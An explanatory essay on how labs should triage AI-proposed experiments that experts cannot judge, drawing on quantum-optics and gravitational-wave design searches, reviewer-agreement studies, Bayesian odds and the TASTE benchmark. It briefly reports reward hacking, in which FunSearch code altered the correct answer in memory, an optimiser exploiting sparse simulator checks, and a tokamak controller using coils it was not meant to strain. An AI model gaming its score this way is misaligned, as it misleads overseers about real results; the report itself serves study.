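# How to decide which AI-proposed experiments to run when experts cannot judge them

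## What makes a proposed experiment hard for experts to judge

Research triage means sorting proposed experiments into those to run now, those to test cheaply first, those to hold back and those to refuse, when there isn't enough money and time to run them all. Laboratory heads, funding panels and research managers do this mostly by expert judgement, in which someone who knows the field reads a proposal and estimates its chance of working. That estimate, made before any test, is the expert prior. AI systems now propose experiments too, in large numbers, and some of their proposals fall outside expert priors, meaning that experts either confidently disbelieve them or have no informed opinion about them. In two well-documented cases from physics, the puzzled experts were the people who had run the software.

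### Two designs that looked wrong

In late 2013 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student of the physicist Anton Zeilinger in Vienna, was trying with colleagues to produce a particular entangled state of three photons. Entangled photons share a single quantum state, so a measurement on one fixes what a measurement on the others will show. After weeks at the blackboard, they had found no arrangement of lasers, crystals and mirrors that would work. Krenn then wrote a program called MELVIN. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes how the program draws optical elements at random from a toolbox, places them in the light paths, calculates the resulting quantum state and reports the arrangement if the state meets the user's criteria. It adds useful arrangements to the toolbox as new building blocks. In about 150 hours on a notebook computer, MELVIN searched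 among some 10<sup>15</sup> possible configurations and found 51 arrangements, each for a different kind of entanglement.

When MELVIN returned a quantum state with more dimensions than Krenn thought possible, Krenn's first thought was "My program has a bug," according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*. Krenn had supplied two crystals, each able to emit a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, which means that the pair has three possible joint values. Two such pairs allow 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so Krenn assumed the state could have at most nine dimensions. In Krenn's own account, collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the state had ten, and it took a few days of discussion with Zeilinger to see why. The limit of nine assumes that each crystal emits one pair. In MELVIN's arrangement, a single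 crystal emits all four photons and nothing in the setup reveals which crystal it was, so both possibilities coexist and the photons' origin becomes another property that can be entangled. Leonard Mandel's group had published the trick in 1991 for a much simpler experiment, but Krenn had not known of it.

Physicists have built some of these designs in the laboratory. MELVIN took one night to design an experiment for the three-photon state that started the project, and physicists took about four more years to produce the state, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* (2017) describes the finished experiment. Krenn's group drew a general method from the ten-dimensional puzzle, and a team in China later put a four-crystal version on a photonic chip and collected data for more than 16 hours. A successor program,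 PyTheus, produced a way of entangling photons that had never interacted, and Krenn was again convinced it was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis supported the design, and Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) then built it successfully at Nanjing University, as they report in *Entangling independent particles by path identity*.

The gravitational-wave case is less settled. LIGO, the American observatory, detects gravitational waves by comparing laser light that has travelled along two four-kilometre arms. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) used a program called Urania to search for better layouts. The search started from a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with adjustable properties. Making a mirror fully transparent amounts to removing it, so the program could change the layout by adjusting continuous properties alone. After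 roughly 1.5 million processor-hours, it had found 50 designs that beat a tuned version of Voyager, a planned LIGO successor, in simulation. The best all-purpose design was up to 4.2 times as sensitive.

Rana Adhikari, who led LIGO's detector optimisation team in the mid-2000s, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that people could not comprehend the AI's first outputs at all. After the team cleaned them up, they found that one design had an extra three-kilometre ring between the main instrument and the light sensor, where light circulates before it is measured. Adhikari said that if a student had proposed this, he would have answered, "No, no, that's ridiculous." The 2023 paper describes the ring as a three-kilometre filter cavity, and the physicists liken its effect to a noise-reduction scheme that theorists had already proposed but that,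 according to Adhikari, nobody had tried.

Quanta Magazine reports that understanding took months of effort, while Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, write that after half a year the team still did not understand the underlying big picture. Both can be true, since the paper explains the workings of three simplified designs out of 50. Nobody has built any of the 50. The group's website, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, lists effects that the optimisation leaves out, including thermal motion in the mirror suspensions and the control of mirror alignment, and warns that adding them may change which designs come out best. The physicists have already had to redo the optimisation once, with a minimum length of five metres, because the first simplified versions contained very short cavities with unacceptably high thermal noise. Several of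 the quantum-optics designs have worked in experiments, whereas the detector's ring has so far been supported only by calculation. Both cases are famous because they turned out well, so we cannot use them to estimate how many strange designs were simply bad.

### Disbelief, ignorance and disagreement

"Experts cannot judge this proposal" can describe three different situations, and a laboratory that treats them alike will waste effort on the wrong remedy.

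Experts may confidently disbelieve the proposal. Krenn's reaction to the ten-dimensional state is a clear example. He disbelieved it because two crystals, each producing one photon pair, should give at most nine combinations. Such a reason is more useful than the verdict, because it shows which assumption the proposal must violate to work. Checking one assumption is usually much easier than running the experiment, and in this case it took days and required no equipment.

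The check can also support the expert's judgement. Dharna and colleagues retell the story of a neural network that learned to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, at the Swiss Plasma Center. The physicists there had doubted that this could be done, but the network held the plasma stable for two seconds. However, it used coils intended for another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, which is why no engineer would have used them. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again, so the team removed the network's access to those coils and retrained it. The physicists had been wrong about whether such a controller could work but right about which coils to leave alone, and a single score from 1 to 10 would have combined the two judgements.

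Experts may also have no informed opinion of a proposal, as with Urania's raw outputs. Adhikari complained that they had "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything", which is a remark about style and contains no claim about physics that anyone could check. An expert pressed for a probability will still give one, and it will probably be low, because unfamiliar things look unlikely. That number should not count as evidence against the proposal. The estimate has to come instead from the record of similar proposals, an independent calculation, or a small trial, such as the tabletop prototype the Caltech group suggests for its detector designs. The laboratory can also pay specialists to study the proposal until they understand it, though half a year of their time is expensive. Klimesch and Krenn, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, argue that physicists will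 need new analysis tools for such designs.

An experiment can also be hard to judge because informed experts disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing to compare pairs of AI-written research reports and pick the better one. Five people judged each of ten pairs. Two judges of the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Suppose one report in each pair is better and each judge independently picks it with probability *p*. Two judges then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.58 when *p* is 0.7, and a majority of five judges would be right about 84% of the time. Assuming independence is generous, since experts with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, but the calculation shows why disagreement calls for more reviewers, asked separately.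 More reviewers would have helped Krenn little if they had all shared the same belief about crystals, and would not have helped Adhikari if none of them could understand the design.

### Directions that no community would propose

Some AI systems deliberately look for unfamiliar research directions. Artiles and colleagues define the "alien space of science" as the set of research directions that are coherent, given what a field already knows, but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. To measure both coherence and the likelihood of being proposed, they extracted 273 "idea atoms" (recurring methods or mechanisms) from 16,068 papers on large language models, and they treat a research direction as a small set *S* of these atoms.

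Coherence, *C*(*S*), comes from a model trained on which atoms occur together in published papers. It is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each atom in the set, given the atoms before it. Availability, *A*(*S*), comes from a second model that represents each author by the atoms in that author's past work and measures how close each author stands to the set. The score is the median closeness among the best-matching authors. Taking the median keeps one prolific generalist from making an idea count as available when no community is near it. After putting both scores on a common scale (written *z*), the sampler ranks candidates by

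*F*(*S*) = (1 − *β*) · *z<sub>C</sub>*(*S*) − *β* · *z<sub>A</sub>*(*S*),

where *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how hard it pushes away from what researchers would think of anyway. The group used *β* = 0.7.

In this definition, "coherent" means that an idea's parts resemble parts that have appeared together in a paper, not that the idea works. The group tested models trained only on papers from before 2025 by selecting 10,000 of about 1.14 million three-atom combinations and counting how many appeared in papers from 2025. When ranked by coherence alone, the selection included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared, compared with about 21 expected by chance. At *β* = 0.4 the total fell to 453, though the number of combinations never seen together before rose from 29 to 40. At *β* = 0.6 the total was only 31. We should expect this decline whether or not the ideas are good, because nobody will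 publish on a direction the following year if nobody is placed to propose it. Ten paid raters with postgraduate training gave the alien ideas the same average overall mark as ideas chosen by Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial language model, but they rated only ten ideas from each source.

A sampler of this kind tends to propose experiments in areas where few reviewers have relevant experience, so the review panel will usually lack the knowledge to judge them. The sampler also cannot distinguish a combination that researchers have overlooked from one they avoid because it is dangerous or unethical. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend screening the output.

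### Cheap proposals, expensive tests

Experts' difficulty in judging proposed experiments would matter little if every proposal could go straight to the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a case where this was possible. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. He chose two candidates from experience, and Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's hypothesis-generating system, chose three. In assays on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the system's three blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to show whether the expert or the system chooses better, but they were few enough to test in a cell assay, so nobody had to decide in advance whose choices to trust.

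Such cases are becoming less typical, because the time and effort needed to propose experiments is falling much faster than the time and effort needed to run them. The scoring models of Artiles and colleagues can rank all 3.35 million three-atom combinations in under 15 minutes, but the group tested 40 ideas, in experiments that ran on computers. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), physicists replaced most runs of the slow detector simulator with a fast learned approximation, and in hours found better designs than direct optimisation did in five days. LIGO, a gravitational wave detector, took more than 20 years from the start of construction to its first detection.

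Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists for a report released in September 2026. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent heavy users of AI, so the percentages suggest the direction of the change more reliably than its size. Automated laboratories will relieve some of the pressure, but they are expensive, suit only some kinds of work, mostly in chemistry, and cannot make cell cultures grow faster.

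### Where disbelief costs little

Expert expectations matter less when a result is easy to check, as in mathematics. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the number *ω* such that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n<sup>ω</sup>* arithmetic operations. The schoolbook method gives 3. Decades of work had lowered this to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier described that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A grant panel asked beforehand to back an attempt to prove 9/4 might reasonably have declined. But once the proof existed, nobody had to weigh it against the old expectation. Outside researchers re-proved the faster method, and the exponent has a formal version in Lean, a program that checks each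 step of a proof written in a formal language.

A checker lets experts accept results they do not yet understand. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed an OpenAI proof correct before digesting the argument, because it had reportedly been formalised in Lean. He found the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". Attempts also cost little. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes an OpenAI announcement that priced the computation behind solutions to ten open problems at roughly $2,000. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant and work out why the proof succeeds, but a wrong proposal wastes little more than computing time.

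Experiments differ in how much doubt a calculation can remove before they are run. Physicists know precisely what each lens and crystal does to a photon, so an independent calculation could remove most of the doubt about PyTheus's design before anyone in Nanjing built it. For the gravitational-wave detector, calculation removes some of the doubt, but not the doubt about the noise sources it omits. For a new claim about what a protein does in a living cell, calculation may remove almost none.

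### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far a cheap check should move an expert is a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic is simplest in odds. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the idea works, divided by the probability of seeing it if the idea does not work. Bayes' rule then says:

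odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

As an invented example, suppose an expert gives a proposed instrument a 5% chance of working, and a simulation passes 80% of the designs that would work and 10% of those that would not. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into 8 to 19, or a probability of about 30%. A fail has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.9 and lowers the probability to about 1%. A pass may well justify a prototype that a 5% chance did not, but it does not show that the expert was wrong, since most designs in this position would still not work.

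The strength of a simulator pass as evidence depends on how often bad designs pass. If the simulator omits an important source of noise and so passes 40% of them, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, and the probability that a passing design is good reaches only about 10%. Running the same simulator again adds nothing, because it repeats the omission. The problem is worse when an optimiser has already searched for designs that score well in the simulator. Then every proposal passes, good or bad, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, so experts need a check that the search did not optimise against. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari met a version of this problem when they calculated sensitivity at too few frequencies. Urania returned designs with narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies, and they had to use 100 frequencies to stop it.

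The rule requires starting odds, and their source depends on whether experts disbelieve the proposal, have no informed opinion of it, or disagree about it. An expert who disbelieves it gives low odds and may also give a reason. Evidence that the reason is wrong would have a very large likelihood ratio. An expert with no informed opinion has no odds to give, so the base rate, the share of similar proposals that succeed when someone runs them, has to be used instead. Experts who disagree give different starting odds. A colleague who began at 50% would end at 89% after the same simulation that took the first expert to 30%. If both figures justify building the prototype, the two can build it without resolving their disagreement.

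### Judging a proposal and judging a result

The difficulties so far concern proposals, where experts must decide whether a test is worth the resources using only arguments, past cases and calculations. Once the experiment has run, they have data and must work out what produced them. A startling result may mean that the idea works or that someone made an error, which is why Krenn's suspicion of a bug was a sensible first response to MELVIN's output. It may also come from reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Dharna and colleagues report that FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program that searches for mathematical constructions by writing code, produced some code that located the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier. An expert could have judged the proposal sound and seen a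 high score without the experiment having produced a valid result.

Judging a finished report and forecasting an experiment's outcome from its proposal take different skills, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other. Artiles and colleagues measured 58% agreement on reports of experiments that had already been run. How well experts can forecast an outcome from the proposal alone has to be measured separately. People who oversee automated alignment researchers (AI systems that do research on making AI safe) must decide how much to rely on each kind of judgement.

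## How well experts predict which research ideas will work

Experts who forecast experiments can disagree, or agree and be wrong. Reliability is how closely experts agree when they judge the same proposal separately, and validity is how closely their verdicts match the experiment's results. A laboratory can measure reliability in an afternoon by giving several people the same proposals. To measure validity, it has to run the proposals, including some that the experts rejected, so most of the evidence is about reliability.

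Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Five physicists reviewing MELVIN's two-crystal design could all have applied the rule that two photon pairs give at most nine dimensions, and all reached the same wrong conclusion. A group can also be accurate even if its members often disagree. The judges of AI-written reports agreed only 58% of the time, but each could have been right 70% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of 25 such judges would be right about 98% of the time.

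For a single reviewer, though, low reliability puts a ceiling on validity. Statisticians often express reliability as an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals and not from the reviewers or from chance. For single grant reviewers, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, list earlier estimates between 0.17 and 0.37. The standard formula for the effect of noise on a correlation is:

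observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of the forecast × reliability of the outcome measure).

A single reviewer's scores at the Austrian Science Fund have a reliability of 0.26, so their correlation with outcomes cannot exceed √0.26, or about 0.51. The correlation would reach that limit only if the outcome were measured perfectly and the reviewer looked for exactly the right qualities.

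### Scoring ideas before and after the work

Few studies directly test whether experts' judgments of ideas predict how well the ideas work, because somebody has to carry out ideas that may be bad. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran such a test in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using 43 ideas in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas and an AI system generated 24. Expert reviewers had scored the written proposals in an earlier study. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each an anonymous idea chosen at random from their preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers who did not know which ideas came from AI scored the papers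 and code, with four or five assigned to each project.

| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure at first, but lower on all of them by the end. Effectiveness, the score closest to measuring whether an idea worked, fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ones, a statistically significant difference. When each idea counts as one data point, the final scores of the AI and human ideas don't differ significantly on any measure. The unequal drops are good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but we don't know which set was better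 in the end.

The early scores gave almost no help in predicting which AI proposals would do better. The correlation between early and late effectiveness scores was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas, and for overall scores it was −0.09 and 0.16. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, so the proposals that most excited reviewers on paper tended, if anything, to score lower on excitement later. These estimates are imprecise, because a correlation across 24 ideas has to reach about 0.40 to be distinguishable from zero by the usual test. Noise in the scores may also hide a useful signal. If both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.5, an underlying correlation of 0.5 would appear as only 0.25.

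The reviewers' comments suggest that many of them assumed the experiments would work instead of forecasting whether they would. One called the outcome of an AI idea hard to predict, and judged it a solid paper "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". A score given on that condition measures how interesting a success would be, not how likely it is. Both are useful, so a review form should ask for them separately.

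Other weaknesses appeared only once the projects were under way or finished. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. Reviewers of finished projects complained about missing comparisons and heavy use of computing power, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. Six AI ideas also called for human raters, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

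Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, generated the AI ideas, and all the ideas, human and AI, concerned new ways of prompting language models. We cannot infer from the AI ideas' drop how far a current system's ideas would fall, especially if the system runs pilot experiments before it proposes anything. We also cannot assume the same drop in biology or physics. The finding about reviewers depends less on the model's age, because their early scores were a poor guide to human ideas too. In a separate test, NLP experts forecasting which of two ideas would perform better were right 48.9% of the time.

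### Grant scores and later impact

Experts did better in a much larger test, grant review. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds applications in the order its review committees rank them. Among 137,215 grants it funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the research. It also went with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%, so the committees had some ability to recognise exceptional work.

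These figures compare grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar publication records, past funding and institutions. The committees therefore learned something from the proposals beyond the applicants' fame. Without adjusting for applicants' backgrounds, the difference in citations was about 20%, so most of the relationship remained after the adjustment.

But the relationship is too weak to predict much about any one grant. The average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen per cent of the average is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In a separate analysis of applications that scored in the top 20 percentiles, the score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Such a weak signal helps a funder that makes thousands of awards, but it would make little difference to a laboratory choosing between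 two proposals.

The NIH record also omits the rejected applications, which matter most for judging whether a rejection was right. Nobody can observe the results of a project that never received money, and applicants who found money elsewhere may not be typical. A small exception is the roughly 1% of funded grants that scored worse than the 50th percentile, which NIH staff must have funded out of order. Among these, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. The staff had presumably seen something in these applications that the committee had missed or undervalued, so the result shows that other information can outweigh a committee's low score, not that poorly scored applications do well in general. Citations are also an imperfect measure of success, since a well-run experiment with a negative result may attract few.

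### How often reviewers agree

Agreement between grant reviewers is often poor. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) replicated the NIH review process, with 43 reviewers assessing the same 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree about quality in either their scores or their written critiques. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

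Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but different panels given the same applications still disagreed. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a 2017 presentation by two of the researchers, Carnes and Pier, reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. Reviewers could easily mistake agreement within their panel for evidence of the proposals' quality.

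These results are consistent with the NIH citation record, because a score that is mostly noise can still contain a slight signal, and 137,215 grants are enough to detect it.

Reviewers agree somewhat more at other funders. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average intraclass correlations of 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good. Stable differences between reviewers, such as some being harsher than others, accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of it arose from the particular application or from unexplained variation in judgement. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members did.

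Adding reviewers helps, at a calculable rate. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Setting *R* to 0.75 and solving for *k* gives *k* = 3(1 − *r*)/*r*. With the single-reviewer values of 0.17 to 0.37, a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application. A funder could justify that expense for a large instrument, but not for an assay that costs less than the reviewers' time. The formula also covers only agreement, so even a panel of 15 could meet the target and be wrong if all the reviewers made the same mistake.

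Reviewers seem to agree more about what to reject than about what to fund. In *Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for poorer applications, but 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Chance explains part of this gap, because two reviewers will often happen to agree on a rejection when most scores fall below the funding line. Still, a funder that can support only a few applications has to choose among the top-scoring ones, where its reviewers agree least.

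### Agreement as a stand-in for outcomes

Some research has no outcome that can be measured soon. For example, a proposal to study the risks of future AI systems may be valuable even though no experiment available today would prove it. For such work, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' preferences as the answer key. This benchmark, which Anthropic published in August 2026, tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

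Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The four first scored alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

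Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 58% figure, each researcher would have picked the better proposal about 62% of the time. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%, so discussion alone did not improve it. Among judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after, but the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons.

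Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree with the answer key 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the key 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. The models answered alone, whereas the researchers had discussed the proposals. Because of that discussion and because the pairs were unusually clear, a laboratory should not expect 77% agreement on its next two proposals.

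The recorded discussions also show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody did not know of relevant earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. The largest category, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Discussion can fail to settle these disagreements, and a small experiment may do so with less effort. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. No experiment can resolve those, so whoever sets the laboratory's priorities has to decide.

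TASTE scores models by how well they match researchers' preferences, so a model loses points when it correctly chooses a proposal that the researchers rejected. Suppose the researchers prefer the better proposal in 80 pairs out of 100. A model that correctly predicted the outcome of every experiment would score only 80%, because it would disagree with the researchers on the other 20 pairs. A model that copied the researchers would score 100% despite choosing the worse proposal 20 times. Training a model to score well on the benchmark would therefore teach it to repeat the researchers' mistakes. TASTE can help show whether a model could replace a colleague's feedback, but not whether to trust the model over the colleague when they disagree.

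### The pull of the familiar

Two large studies suggest that reviewers share a preference for ideas close to what their field already does. Averaging more opinions does not remove a shared preference.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, redesigned a grant competition for research on hormone-related disease at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the fraction of all possible pairs of its standard medical keywords that had never appeared together in the published literature.

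The most novel proposals received lower scores, although scores rose with novelty at first and fell mainly in the most novel fifth. This analysis used 689 pairings with enough information to adjust for the applicant's record and the proposal's length, topic and format. Even with these adjustments, Boudreau and colleagues say they cannot rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average, in which case the low scores were correct. They did not compare the scores with later results.

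Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of roughly one point between the most distant reviewer and the closest. Random assignment of reviewers makes this finding firmer. Boudreau and colleagues favour the explanation that specialists see more of a proposal's flaws. The gap means that scores from different reviewers are not directly comparable. A proposal that happens to go to three specialists starts at a disadvantage against one that goes to three outsiders, even if the specialists' comments are more useful.

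In the 2026 survey *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues took puzzles from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses, and sent each paper's authors five of them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings of novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue the idea. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled the ones in their own papers, which they also rated as more feasible and more probable, but less novel. A one-point rise in rated probability went with a 0.31-point rise in willingness, compared with 0.12 points for novelty.

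The scientists had a good reason to find the familiar hypotheses more probable, because each had already done the research and had evidence about their own hypotheses that they lacked about the others. The survey measured what scientists said they would pursue, and nobody tested which hypotheses were true. The scientists also knew that the ideas came from AI, which may have affected their answers.

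Whatever its cause, the preference for ideas close to existing work matters when people choose from a long list of AI proposals. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced hypotheses about as diverse as those of human authors. If each scientist then chooses according to this preference, much of that diversity is lost before any experiment begins. A laboratory can check for this by comparing the proposals it funds with the full list it received.

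### When intuition deserves trust

Expert intuition can be good in some fields. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out why some professionals have remarkable intuition and others only believe they do. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often recognised a workable plan at once and were usually right to act on it. Kahneman had spent years documenting errors of judgement, so the two expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

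Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that an intuitive judgement deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions, because infections produce recurring signs and the nurses saw many infants and learned which ones fell ill. They could detect some life-threatening infections before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how.

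Confidence does not make a judgment accurate when these conditions are missing. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure of how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. He called this the illusion of validity. The confidence filter in TASTE raised agreement between researchers, but nobody knows whether it raised their accuracy, so that result does not contradict Kahneman's.

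In a laboratory, the conditions hold for some judgements and not for others. A technician who has run an assay hundreds of times, and seen each result within days, has probably learned to predict when a protocol will fail. A scientist who approves five large projects in a career, each taking several years, has had little chance to learn to predict which projects will fail. Selection further limits learning, because scientists often find out when a project they approved has failed but rarely find out that a project they rejected would have worked, so their mistaken rejections go uncorrected.

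Proposals outside expert priors also make the first condition harder to meet. The rule that misled Krenn works for ordinary arrangements, but MELVIN's design was unusual. Experts with real skill can apply that skill to cases unlike those they learned from without noticing the difference. It is therefore more useful to ask reviewers how many similar experiments they have seen through to a result than how confident they are.

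When the conditions are not met, consistency alone can improve a forecast. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from the results of a personality test. The researcher Lewis Goldberg fitted a separate statistical formula for each clinician, imitating how that clinician weighed the test's scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They used no better knowledge, but they always gave the same answer to the same case. A research panel could get some of the same benefit by scoring a few fixed questions separately and combining the scores by a rule it chose in advance, but any error that the panel's members share would remain.

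### What an expert's "no" is worth

The likelihood ratio shows how much an expert's rejection should change the estimated odds that a proposal will succeed. Suppose experts reject 70% of the proposals that would succeed and 80% of those that would fail. The likelihood ratio of a rejection is then 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875, so a rejection multiplies the odds of success by 0.875. If 10% of such proposals succeed, the odds before review are 1 to 9. After a rejection they are 0.875 to 9, which is a probability of 8.9%, about one percentage point lower than before.

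Of 1,000 proposals, 100 would succeed and 900 would fail. The experts would approve 30 of the successes and 180 of the failures, so 14.3% of the approved proposals would succeed. With money for 210 tests, a laboratory would find 30 successes by testing the ones its experts approved and about 21 by choosing proposals at random. The experts are therefore worth consulting about what to test first, but a laboratory that treated their rejections as final would miss 70 of the 100 ideas that work.

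An expert's rejection can be much stronger evidence than this. If experts rejected only 10% of eventual successes and still rejected 80% of failures, the likelihood ratio would be 0.125, and a rejection would lower the probability of success from 10% to 1.4%. Experts come closer to this accuracy when they have seen many similar experiments, or when they can name a physical law, a known hazard or a failed earlier attempt that the proposal would have to get around.

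Several rejections are not necessarily stronger evidence than one. Five independent rejections, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.875, would multiply the odds by 0.875<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.51, and lower a 10% chance of success to 5.4%. If all five reviewers relied on the same textbook rule, their rejections count as only one, and the chance falls only to about 8.9%. Comparing the reviewers' reasons is a quick way to tell which case applies.

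Few laboratories know the ratio for their own experts. They can estimate it only by recording the experts' verdicts before the work starts and then running some of the proposals the experts rejected. Until then, it is reasonable to assume a ratio near 1 for unfamiliar proposals that experts reject without a checkable reason, which means the probability of success depends almost entirely on the base rate.

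## How often counterintuitive proposals succeed

Published success rates for AI proposals range from 0.4% to 75%. They are of little use as base rates until we know what each group counted as a success and which proposals it left out.

### What counts as success

"Success" can mean that an idea beats a baseline, such as the existing method or a control treatment, in one experiment. It can also mean that the result replicates when someone repeats the experiment with new data, or that the idea transfers to a new setting, such as a larger AI model, or patients instead of cells in a dish. Many ideas that beat a baseline fail to replicate or transfer, so success rates usually fall as the definition gets stricter.

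The success rate for the same experiments can change with the definition of success. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the results of repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the 97 studies that originally reported an effect, 35 (36%) showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction when repeated. The teams who repeated the studies judged that 39% had replicated. In 47% of cases, the original effect size fell within the repeat's margin of error. When the researchers pooled the old and new data, 68% of the effects were significant, but this figure is generous because the original studies probably exaggerated many effects.

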